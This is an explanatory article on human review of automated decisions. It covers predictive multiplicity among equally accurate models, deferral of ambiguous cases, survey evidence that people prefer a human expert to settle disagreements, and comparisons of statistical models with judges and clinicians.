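# Human review of automated decisions: why people want it, and whether it can scale when many predictions are ambiguous

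## Automated decisions, ambiguous predictions and deferral to a person

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, wholly or mostly, from recorded facts about that person. Banks use such systems for loan applications, employers for job applications, hospitals for diagnosis, and courts for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The person whom the decision concerns is called the decision subject. Human review means that a person with the power to decide the case examines it, either before the decision takes effect or on appeal. How much human review an organisation needs depends on how many of its predictions are open to dispute, which in turn depends on how the predictions are made.

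### From facts to a decision

Most automated decisions rely on a model, a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases. A lender's records, for example, show what earlier borrowers earned and owed, and whether they repaid. The model takes a new applicant's income and debts and returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an outcome such as repayment. In the simplest models, each fact has a weight, and the score depends on the weighted sum.

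To turn a score into a decision, the organisation has to choose a threshold. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule, which is to predict "yes" if the score is at or above the threshold and "no" otherwise. The threshold need not be one half, because one kind of mistake may be worse than the other. Suppose the score is p, a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from predicting yes and p × M from predicting no, and the two are equal when p = F / (F + M). If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/4. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a common threshold for diagnosing ovarian tumours, a 10% risk of cancer. By the same arithmetic, that threshold treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as needless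 surgery. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these harms, because no data set contains the weights.

### Equally accurate models that err on different people

Several different models often fit past cases equally well. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each. The example is abstract, so suppose the people are a lender's past borrowers. The two facts are whether a borrower had a mortgage and whether she ran a business, and the borrowers who repaid were those with exactly one of the two.

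| Mortgage | Business | Past outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse | lend |
| No | Yes | 25 repaid | lend | lend | refuse | lend |
| Yes | No | 25 repaid | lend | refuse | lend | lend |
| Yes | Yes | 25 defaulted | lend | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each model is wrong about one group of 25 people and right about the other 75. No model that adds up weights can do better on these data, because each fact's weight is fixed and so cannot raise an applicant's score when that fact is present alone but lower it when both are present. Models A, C and D would lend to an applicant with a mortgage and no business, while model B would refuse her. The four models are equally accurate, so the lender cannot choose between them on accuracy, and whether she gets the loan depends on which one the lender's analyst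 happened to keep.

Marx and his co-authors named this predictive multiplicity, meaning that models of about equal accuracy give the same person different predictions. A prediction is ambiguous if it would change under another, equally good model. In the table, all 100 predictions are ambiguous, but exchanging any one model for another changes only 50 of them. Marx and his co-authors call the first figure ambiguity and the second discrepancy, and they prove an upper limit on discrepancy. Two models with yes-or-no outputs can differ about a person only where one of them is wrong, so they cannot have more disagreements than combined errors. If the best model has an error rate of R and another model's error rate is at most ε higher, the limit is 2R + ε. The models in the table reach this limit, since each has an error rate of 25% and they disagree on 50% of predictions. The limit rises with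 R, so equally good models can disagree more where outcomes are hard to predict. Ambiguity can exceed the limit, because different models can disagree with the best model about different people.

The Rashomon set defines "equally good" models as all those of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 compared competing models to the witnesses who give conflicting testimonies in Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) puts the usual margin at a 1–3% drop in accuracy. Marx and his co-authors point out that a model that does slightly worse on old data may do better on new cases, so a tiny difference is no reason to exclude it, as a margin of zero would. Widening the margin can increase the number of ambiguous predictions but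 never reduce it, because it only adds models to the set.

A large Rashomon set does not by itself mean that many people's results are in doubt, because a thousand different formulas can sort everyone the same way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of near-best models from how much they disagree about individuals. But a definition of the set that fixes the data and the type of model leaves out much of what developers decide. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, adds the choices of which records to clean or drop, which facts to include and how to select the final model. Developers make some of these choices for a reason and others by habit. A few are arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that starts the random steps in training.

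Models can also disagree about a person's risk while making identical decisions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) show two models that give everyone the same yes or no, though one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40%. That gap matters when a doctor or a judge reads the number itself.

### Self-consistency

Calling a prediction ambiguous does not show how evenly the models divide. One dissenting model in a thousand is enough for the label, and so is an even split. Cooper and her co-authors measure the division with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person. To estimate it, they draw many new training sets at random from the original records, fit a model to each and compare the results for the same person. If B models include B₀ that predict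 no and B₁ that predict yes, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The denominator counts every way of picking one model and then a different one, and the numerator counts the picks that disagree. If ten models split 10–0, no picks disagree and self-consistency is 1. It drops quickly as the split becomes more even, to 0.80 at 9–1 and 0.64 at 8–2. A 5–5 split gives 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 disagreeing picks out of 90, so self-consistency is 1 − 50/90, or about 0.44. This is below one half because only four of the nine other models share any given model's prediction. With more models, the minimum approaches 0.5, the probability that two tosses of a fair coin match.

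Cooper and colleagues show how much agreement between models can vary, using 100 models fitted to COMPAS, a widely used dataset on American defendants and whether they reoffended. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend. For another defendant, the models split evenly, so the prediction would depend on which model a court happened to use.

Self-consistency measures agreement among models without comparing their predictions with actual outcomes, so a hundred models can agree and all be wrong. It also covers every model that the training process produces, while the Rashomon set includes only those that pass a test of accuracy. Studies that use the two approaches on the same data can therefore report quite different amounts of ambiguity without either being wrong.

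### Disagreement, borderline scores and unpredictable outcomes

People call predictions "uncertain" for quite different reasons: equally good models may disagree about a person, one model's score may lie close to the threshold, or the outcome may be impossible for any model to predict from the recorded facts. The last two can occur separately, as the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours shows. A patient with an estimated risk of 10% is at the threshold, yet her outcome is fairly predictable, because nine in ten such patients have no cancer. A patient with a risk of 50% is so far above the threshold that the decision to operate is easy, even though she is as likely to have cancer as not.

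When models disagree, it is unclear which one is right, and better modelling can reduce that uncertainty. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, recommend collecting more labelled cases of the kind in dispute. Developers can also use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, usually by majority vote. This makes the result more stable, but the models still disagree. More data of the same kind solves only part of the problem, as Barreñada and colleagues found when they trained 59,400 models to assess the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in which patients they were trained on, increasing the training sample from 400 to 10,000 patients cut the average share of models that disagreed with the majority decision from 6% to 1%. When the type of model, the measurements and the hospital also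 varied, the share fell only from 12% to 11%. Barreñada and colleagues suggest addressing those sources of disagreement with common definitions, standard measurement and studies across several hospitals.

A person's score may be borderline because they are close to a boundary on which all the models agree. Retraining does little in these cases. More accurate measurement of the facts may show that the person is clear of the boundary, and the organisation can ask whether it has put the threshold in the right place. In data on heart failure, Singh and colleagues found that every doubtful patient was of this sort, and they advise review by an expert clinician instead of a new model. Self-consistency can miss such cases. In Singh and colleagues' example of a hypothetical university, ten admissions models unanimously accept both Alice and Mary, so both have a perfect self-consistency score of 1.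 Alice would keep her place with slightly different grades, but Mary's grade average is only 0.01 above that of Mike, about whom the models split 5–5.

When an outcome is inherently unpredictable, two people with identical records can have different outcomes, and even the best possible model can't tell them apart. Ganesh and colleagues note that adding more models of the same facts helps little. A human reviewer who reads only the same file has no extra information either. A different kind of information, such as from an interview or a further test, might help. Otherwise, the organisation has to decide as a matter of policy how to treat people whose outcomes nobody can predict.

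These conditions often occur together. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on college admissions, two models disagreed least about applicants at the top and bottom of the score range and most about those in the middle. A middling score therefore suggests that models may disagree, but it can't reliably replace comparing their predictions. Singh and her co-authors compared a measure of disagreement between models with a measure of how easily small changes in the facts flip a prediction. Among the cases that either measure flagged, the two were almost uncorrelated, partly because excluding cases that neither measure flagged weakens any correlation. Many systems nonetheless report a single confidence score, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) defines as a measure of how certain or reliable a prediction is. A score from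 one model does not show what an equally good model would have predicted.

### Where a person comes in

A system that detects a doubtful case can abstain, meaning that it declines to make a prediction. The abstention rate is the share of cases in which it does so. In deferral, the system also passes the case to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) likewise distinguishes the two by what happens next. A human expert handles a deferred case, whereas abstention may only mean that a default applies or that nothing happens. For the decision subject, nothing happening is often the worse result. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that "abstaining on a loan application is effectively denying it". A job applicant whose file sits unread in a queue is in much the same position. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026),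 on the deployment of AI agents in companies, argues that an abstention or deferral rate alone cannot show whether a system is acceptable.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers all the different ways organisations bring people into automated decisions. One is universal sign-off, in which a person approves every output before it takes effect. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* gives the example of a physician who must review each diagnostic recommendation before treatment. Reviewers then have to check every case, however good the model is.

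When a system defers before a decision is made, people review only the cases it picks out. The US Federal Housing Administration, for example, insures home loans, and its parent department, HUD, runs a scorecard that rates each one "Accept" or "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, "Accept" means that the agency will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with some exceptions, while "Refer" means that a human underwriter must assess it. Lenders are not allowed to accept or deny a loan on the scorecard's assessment alone. Other systems use the model's own score. They decide yes above one threshold and no below a lower one, and send the cases in between to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that organisations still lack practical guidance on where to set the two thresholds.

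Review on appeal begins when someone objects to a decision they have received. *Human Review of Automated Decision*, part of a report on systems that use mental-health data, uses the term "human review" only for this review after a decision. Appeals limit the workload to contested cases, but they miss people who do not know that a computer made the decision or who lack the time to object, and the harm may already have happened. EDPS (2025) considers oversight most consequential while a system is running, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

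Meyer and her co-authors found that survey participants preferred to let a human expert decide when two equally good models disagree. But deferring ambiguous predictions to a person could involve a large number of cases. In the COMPAS data, Marx and his co-authors found that models within one percentage point of the best could change the prediction for 44% of people. An organisation that deferred every such case would send nearly half its caseload to human reviewers, which would bring back much of the cost and delay that automation was meant to remove.

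## The case for a human decision-maker

When two equally accurate models disagree about a person, neither prediction is more reliable than a coin toss. Each model's errors are the cases that both models get wrong plus the disputed cases that it alone gets wrong. Since the totals are equal, each model must be wrong in exactly half of the disputed cases. In the lending example, models A and B disagreed about 50 borrowers, and each was right about 25 of them.

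The case for a human decision-maker can start from this result, and it doesn't require people to predict better than models in general. A loan officer who takes over a disputed application only has to do better than a coin toss, perhaps by asking for a missing document or noticing something the records leave out. Even an officer who does no better can hear the applicant out, consider her circumstances, explain the decision and be held responsible for it.

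Lenders have their own reason to want human review. Meyer and colleagues give the example of US credit law, which requires lenders to justify refusals. A refusal is harder to justify when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

The coin-toss comparison applies to a pair of models. If 99 out of 100 models agree about an applicant, the one that disagrees is a much weaker reason to have a human decide the case. The argument therefore supports a human decision most clearly when good models are evenly split, and less clearly supports having a human decide every case with an ambiguous prediction.

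### A survey on settling disagreements between models

Meyer and her co-authors asked US adults how an organisation should settle such cases. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed 358 responses. In a preliminary study, 199 people had rated 18 possible uses of AI by how much was at stake and how far each decision had an objectively right answer. The researchers picked eight of these tasks, which combined high or low stakes with high or low uncertainty. The AI selects people for a reward in four of the tasks and for a punishment in the other four.

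| Task | Stakes | Uncertainty | Framing | Extra cost shown | Suggested a human unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours on scans | High | Low | Reward | 15 minutes' longer wait at appointments | 38 of 45 |
| Access to a preventive care plan | High | High | Reward | 15 minutes' longer wait at appointments | 35 of 43 |
| Putting employees on probation | High | High | Punishment | 15 minutes' more paperwork a week | 35 of 43 |
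| Choosing whom to audit for tax | High | Low | Punishment | $5 fee to file taxes | 23 of 45 |
| Removing fake online reviews | Low | Low | Punishment | More advertisements on the site | 35 of 45 |
| Moving passengers off a full flight | Low | High | Punishment | $5 on each ticket | 28 of 45 |
| Early access to a discount app | Low | Low | Reward | Two days' longer delivery | 28 of 46 |
| Airline seat upgrades | Low | High | Reward | $5 on each ticket | 22 of 46 |

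The survey opened with a short lesson on multiplicity, which showed two AI systems that each identified four of five pictures of cats and dogs correctly but got a different one wrong. Each respondent then read about one of the eight tasks. In the tumour scenario, for example, a hospital plans to use an AI system that agrees with its doctors most of the time. Respondents rated whether the system would make good decisions, whether it would make fair ones, whether it was appropriate to use, and whether they would feel comfortable if it decided about them.

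Next, they learned of a second system that agreed with the experts just as often but disagreed with the first about some cases. They wrote down what the organisation should do when the two systems disagreed, and rated the four statements again. Finally, each respondent chose eight times between two options drawn at random from a list of up to six. Meyer and her co-authors left out the favourable default where it made no sense, such as for upgrades to a fixed number of first-class seats.

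| What to do when the two systems disagree | Share of its pairs in which respondents chose it |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
| Train a more complex model and use its output | about 60% |
| Give the person the desirable outcome | about 58% |
| Use the original model's decision | about 42% |
| Give the person the undesirable outcome | about 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 27.9% |

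Meyer and colleagues report the rates for the human expert and the random choice directly, and the other four are calculated from the differences they report between options. If respondents had no preferences, every option would score 50%. Each rate is the share of pairs in which respondents chose that option, so the results do not show that 79.5% of respondents would put a human first. The human expert scored higher than every other option by a statistically significant margin, and preferences did not differ significantly by education or by experience with AI.

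The preference for a human was about ten percentage points stronger in high-stakes tasks than in low-stakes ones. Respondents were more willing to grant the desirable outcome by default when the task offered a reward, and more willing to accept the undesirable outcome when it imposed a punishment. Whether the task had an objectively right answer made no significant difference in the tests Meyer and her co-authors planned in advance.

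Respondents disliked the usual machine learning practice of keeping one good model and ignoring the others. They were fairly comfortable with a more complex model, and Meyer and colleagues suspect that they expected it to be sophisticated enough to find the right answer. That expectation may be wrong, because combining models often adds little accuracy in predictions about people. It can also hide the models' original disagreement from someone who wants to contest the result.

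The low score for random choice conflicts with the view, long held by many philosophers, that lotteries are a fair way to share scarce goods. Respondents preferred even the original model to random choice by about 14 percentage points. Yet Meyer and colleagues point out that the two options are much alike for someone who encounters the system once, because she can't know either result in advance and neither involves further thought about her case. They suggest that respondents may have imagined dealing with the system repeatedly, or may have valued a fixed model as more predictable and accountable. Another possibility is that the use of machine learning leads people to assume there is a best answer, which makes a lottery seem crude. The survey did not test these explanations.

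In written answers given before they saw the list of options, 244 of the 358 respondents suggested a person, so the list did not create the preference for a human. The next most common suggestion, defaulting to the desirable outcome, came from 21. Seventeen people proposed a specific rule, and ten proposed a random choice, half of them for seat upgrades. Six wanted to ask the person the decision was about, for instance how a passenger felt about taking another flight.

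However, the scenarios may have encouraged this answer. In all eight, the organisation checks its AI by how often it agrees with human experts. That standard makes the expert right by definition, so asking one is the obvious way to settle a disagreement. Many real systems are instead checked against outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a defendant reoffended, which experts can also predict wrongly. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of what people would want if they knew that the human was also often wrong.

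Learning about multiplicity did not lower the overall fairness ratings. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the two statements about good and fair decisions fell by an average of 0.12 points, while agreement with the two about whether to use the system rose by 0.13. Meyer and colleagues suggest that scholars may have overestimated the problem, that respondents may not have grasped it, or that the survey may have failed to capture their views. They also expect that the ratings would have been lower if respondents had learned whether the systems disagreed about them personally. In this survey, respondents did not turn against the AI system when they learned that another was equally good. They wanted a human to settle the disagreements, which is a smaller demand than having a human make every decision.

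### Small costs and an unstated workload

Respondents generally cared about cost, choosing options with no extra cost about 22 percentage points more often than options with one. The difference was not statistically significant in three high-stakes tasks, where respondents chose the costlier option 44% of the time for detecting tumours, 47% for access to the care plan and 45% for job probation. These results don't show that people will pay whatever human judgement costs when their health or job is at stake. Respondents still leaned slightly towards the free option, and with only about 45 people per task, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

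The costs were also very small. Meyer and her co-authors meant them to be an annoyance and not a barrier, and nobody had to weigh a doctor's opinion against a delay of several months or a large bill. The survey assigned the costs at random, so they did not reflect what each option would really require. A respondent might see a human expert at no extra cost and a random choice that added $5 to the ticket. This is a sensible way to separate people's views on the method from their views on the price, but it means respondents did not face the choice an organisation faces, where the human is usually the expensive option.

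Respondents also did not learn how many cases would go to a person or how much work the reviewers would have. They read that multiplicity is common in AI and that the human would decide only when the two systems disagreed, and they saw a diagram in which the systems' selections partly overlapped. One respondent may have pictured a doctor rechecking one scan in a hundred, and another may have pictured nearly half. Both would have chosen the same option, although a hospital could easily provide only the first amount of review.

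### Reasons for wanting a person

Meyer and her co-authors did not ask respondents why they preferred a human. One likely reason is that people want to be heard. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 1,710 Americans read a story in which John Smith was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions also differed in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. Respondents then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

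A hearing raised the average rating by 0.30 points, while replacing the human with an algorithm lowered it by 0.47. In the second experiment, 5,086 people read only the bail story. There, a hearing raised the average rating by 0.29 points, and using an algorithm lowered it by 0.58.

Respondents considered a hearing before an algorithm fairer than no hearing, even though John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the benefit of a hearing before a human and one before an algorithm. They also estimated which beliefs accounted for the human's advantage in the bail case. The belief that John had a chance to voice his arguments accounted for only 2% of it, and the belief that the decision-maker understood his perspective for 12%. Beliefs about thoroughness accounted for 27% and beliefs about accuracy for 29%, even though the stories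 had described both decision-makers as highly accurate. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the experiment could not check, but they suggest that the wish to be heard mainly leads people to want a hearing and adds little to their preference for a human to conduct it.

Explanations had a similar effect. In the version of the story with clear reasoning, the decision followed a flowchart that let John or anyone else see how much each factor mattered and what would happen if the facts changed. This raised the fairness rating by about 0.30 points in both experiments, again for humans and algorithms alike. In the bail experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised the rating by about as much as using an algorithm lowered it, so an algorithm that offered both seemed roughly as fair as a human who offered neither. This comparison matters to organisations whose staff decide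 from the file alone and do not explain their reasoning clearly.

A flowchart can show how a decision was made without showing that it was justified. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts about an AI system that Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal rentals. Twenty of them judged the decision-maker's integrity partly by the grounds for its decisions. They wanted relevant evidence and a clear statement of the rule that an owner had broken. One objected that the size of an apartment and a neighbour's complaint proved nothing. A human official can answer that objection only with better evidence than the system has.

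People also worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them. Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this concern "uniqueness neglect". They found that people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. In a reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) stressed that patients weigh this resistance against factors such as cost and performance, and do not always reject care from AI.

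This worry has some basis, because a model can take account of a circumstance only if somebody recorded it. An applicant whose income fell because of a brief illness may look the same as one whose income fell for good, but a person can ask which it was. Eight of the owners Yurrita and colleagues interviewed expected a civil servant to understand the nuances of a case and fill in information the AI lacked. This reason for human review fits disputed predictions best, but it applies only if the reviewer looks beyond the record.

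Yurrita and her co-authors followed the interviews with an experiment on 223 people. In one version, the AI decided which owners should receive a warning letter. In the other, it flagged suspicious rentals and a civil servant decided. Respondents considered the arrangement with the civil servant more able, more benevolent and higher in integrity, and rated the process as fairer by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. Perceived ability and integrity helped explain the gain in fairness. Once the analysis accounted for these, benevolence made no significant difference, and on average respondents did not consider even the civil servant benevolent. As in the bail experiment, people seemed to value the human more for competence than for kindness.

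A less comfortable reason for wanting a human decision-maker is that a human may be easier to persuade. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred humans because they expected to be able to persuade them to decide favourably. Some of their own interviewees wanted the same opportunity. One acknowledged that owners might lie to an official but still wanted them to have "a chance to at least defend and argue". This influence is valuable when the record contains a mistake or the rule does not suit the case. But it also favours people who argue well, and a false story may succeed as easily as a true one. It is reasonable for decision subjects to want influence either way, but the organisation has to ask whether it makes decisions more accurate or only more favourable to persistent people.

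The last reason is that people want someone to hold responsible. In principle this is a strong argument for a person, since an official, unlike a model, can answer questions, admit a mistake and face discipline. But the evidence that it influences people's preferences is weaker than for the other reasons, and none of these experiments measured blame or responsibility. The nearest evidence comes from the interviews, in which one owner said of the AI system that "there has to be someone checking". Only three of the 21 interviewees were interested in the people who had designed the system or prepared its data.

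Yurrita and colleagues consider this view of responsibility too narrow. Designers make many of the choices that shape a decision, and several organisations may supply parts of the system, each seeing little of what the others have done. They call this a problem of many hands. The official who signs the warning letter may take the blame for choices that somebody else made long before. The official can be meaningfully responsible only with the authority to change the result and enough time and information to use it. The public may not insist on these conditions. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that a human with the final say closed the fairness gap even when that person barely scrutinised the algorithm's recommendation.

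### When every employer uses the same model

The reasons above concern how one organisation treats one person. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose argument Meyer and colleagues discuss, believe that the more serious problem with arbitrary decisions arises across many organisations. Suppose that one hiring manager interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but in Creel and Hellman's view it does not wrong the candidates it excludes. The candidates could complain only that the manager has chosen a poor way to find good staff, and an employer does not owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. They would have a real grievance if the employer had promised to use other criteria, or if the rule were a cover for racial discrimination, but the wrong would then be the broken promise or the discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

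If a manager hires only people with purple shoelaces, a candidate without them can apply elsewhere, because other managers have different quirks. But if all employers use the same screening software, a quirk in it excludes the same people from every job, however well qualified they are. Losing access to most jobs or loans is a grave harm, and whoever causes it needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule doesn't provide. Even a rule that serves the employers' interests may not be justified, since a small gain in efficiency might not be reason enough to shut a person out of work.

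Suppose an applicant applies to five employers, and half of a set of equally good models would reject her. If all five employers use the same model, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being rejected by all of them. If each employer picks one of the models independently, the chance is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The reduction would be smaller if the models were trained on similar data, because such models tend to make mistakes about the same people. Employers that buy software from different suppliers may therefore still reject the same applicants.

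Creel and Hellman's argument concerns employers and lenders, and it is less convincing for other organisations. A hospital owes its patients competent care, and a court owes defendants a decision based on relevant reasons. Either can wrong a person in a single decision by relying on an arbitrary feature of a model. People also usually cannot turn to another public body, as they can to another employer. A citizen deals with one tax authority, so an arbitrary rule there applies to everyone from the start.

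Even for employers and lenders, the argument supports human review only indirectly. Human reviewers can break the pattern, because a reviewer at one firm may accept an applicant whom a reviewer at another would reject. But the variety of their judgements protects the applicant, and models can provide variety too. Creel and Hellman favour picking a model at random from a set of good ones for each decision. An applicant whom nine out of ten good models accept would then have a 90% chance with each employer, and every acceptance would rest on some model's assessment of her. Human reviewers may provide little variety if they follow the same guidance or see the same score before they decide.

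Random selection, however, is close to what respondents to Meyer and colleagues' survey liked least. When there are only two models and they disagree, choosing one at random amounts to tossing a coin for the outcome. With many models, the two methods differ because the odds of each outcome match the share of models that predict it, but respondents did not judge that version. They also considered one organisation at a time, so nobody asked them to imagine an applicant whom the same software had rejected at every firm in the industry. They might find a lottery among models more acceptable if they knew it could prevent this. Until somebody tests that, independent human reviewers have a practical advantage over random selection as a source of variety, because people already accept them.

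## The case for leaving the decision to the model

When reviewers differ, an applicant rejected by one firm may still be accepted by another. Within a single organisation, though, these differences make her result depend on who opens her file. People who would leave the decision to the model think this is the greater unfairness, and they want the organisation to choose one good model, test it and apply it to everyone.

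As long as its owner does not change it, a model gives two people with identical records the same score, whoever they are and whenever they apply. It decides immediately, and once the organisation has paid to build and check it, each extra case costs almost nothing. The organisation can also test the model on thousands of past cases before using it on new ones, count its errors, and alter one fact in a file to see whether the result changes. A loan officer would need months to read that many files, and might recognise an altered file as one they had already read.

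The savings are less certain than the speed. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, put the cost of resolving a dispute at $100,000 with human arbitrators and a flat $10,000 with their automated one, but they are selling the product. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), on insurance records, treats the savings over manual processing as still needing rigorous measurement. A cheaper decision is only worth having if it is about as good as the one it replaces, so the case for the model depends on how well people decide without one.

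### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he selected them, that compared clinicians' predictions with a statistical formula's. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

By 1996 there were 136 such studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that the formula was almost always equal or superior. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found the formula about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most studies,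 the formula had a small advantage or none. But equal accuracy is enough for an organisation that wants to automate, because the formula is cheaper.

These comparisons are about how to combine facts once somebody has gathered them. Grove and Meehl's examples include test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings, so a formula may depend on a person who has met the applicant. A loan officer may therefore still learn something useful by asking about a drop in income, but the findings suggest that she should add the answer to the file and let the formula weigh it.

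### The same claim before different officials

People deciding alone also disagree with each other, sometimes widely. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag studied US decisions on asylum, the protection given to people who fear persecution at home. Their data included 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

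If those two Miami judges received the same mix of cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them, even if the lenient judge would have granted every claim that the strict one granted. Assuming that each claim had a right answer, at least one judge was wrong in each disagreement, as with two models. Their error rates must then add up to at least 83%, so one of them was wrong in at least 41.5% of cases.

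More recent figures are just as far apart. The research project TRAC publishes each immigration judge's record over about six years. In its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), judges' asylum grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. Luck cannot explain gaps this large. TRAC includes only judges with at least 100 decisions, and for a judge who grants half of all claims, chance would rarely shift the rate over 100 cases by more than 15 percentage points.

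Some of the gap may still come from differences in the cases. TRAC's *Asylum Decisions Vary Widely Across Judges and Courts* explains that judges in one court are comparable if the court assigns cases at random, which it may not do for detained or juvenile applicants. The national grant rate also fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, so a judge who heard mostly recent cases would look stricter than one who heard mostly older cases.

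The same judge also treats cases differently from day to day, according to the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. Over longer periods the changes can be large. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. TRAC notes that policy and the type of case also affect these rates.

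The June 2026 denial rate of 94% also shows why consistency is not enough. Two judges who each denied 94% of claims at random, without reading the files, would agree about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), compared with 50% if they each denied half at random.

A model could not easily fix asylum decisions either. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no later event shows whether an asylum claim was sound, so a model would have to learn from past decisions made by the same inconsistent judges.

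### The New York bail study

Bail decisions are easier to check, because a judge who releases a defendant before trial soon learns whether the defendant returns to court, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* (2025) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Because decision-makers see only their lenient mistakes, they may become too harsh.

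It is hard to compare a judge with a model because court records don't show whether jailed defendants would have returned to court. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court. A model would also release 70, including 60 of the people the judge released, and 8 of those 60 miss court. The judge jailed the other ten. If all ten would have returned, the model's total is 8 missed appearances, and if none would have, it is 18. The judge's total of 14 falls between the two, so we can't tell from the records whether the model is better or worse.

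In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial way to compare a model's bail decisions with judges' decisions, even though only released defendants can miss a court date. They had records on more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model to predict who would fail to appear. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to pick out the riskiest, treating them as jailed until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The remaining defendants missed fewer appearances than those the stricter judges had released.

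The judges also made mistakes in cases that were not borderline. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In a simulation covering all defendants, the model could have cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances.

Those two figures are the study's best known and its least secure. To get them, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If judges had jailed people for good reasons that were not in the records, the estimates would be too favourable to the model. The comparison between lenient and strict judges needs no such estimate, and it also favoured the model. But the model never decided a real case, and the data are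 now more than a decade old.

### Language models against professionals

Meehl's formulas and the bail model needed facts in a fixed format. Large language models read and write ordinary text, so they can work from a whole case file. Researchers have begun to compare them with professionals.

In law, the clearest difference so far between AI models and judges is in consistency. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges somewhat, but the model followed precedent regardless. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another test, on the rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law applies. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some mistakes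 of fact and law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no such mistakes.

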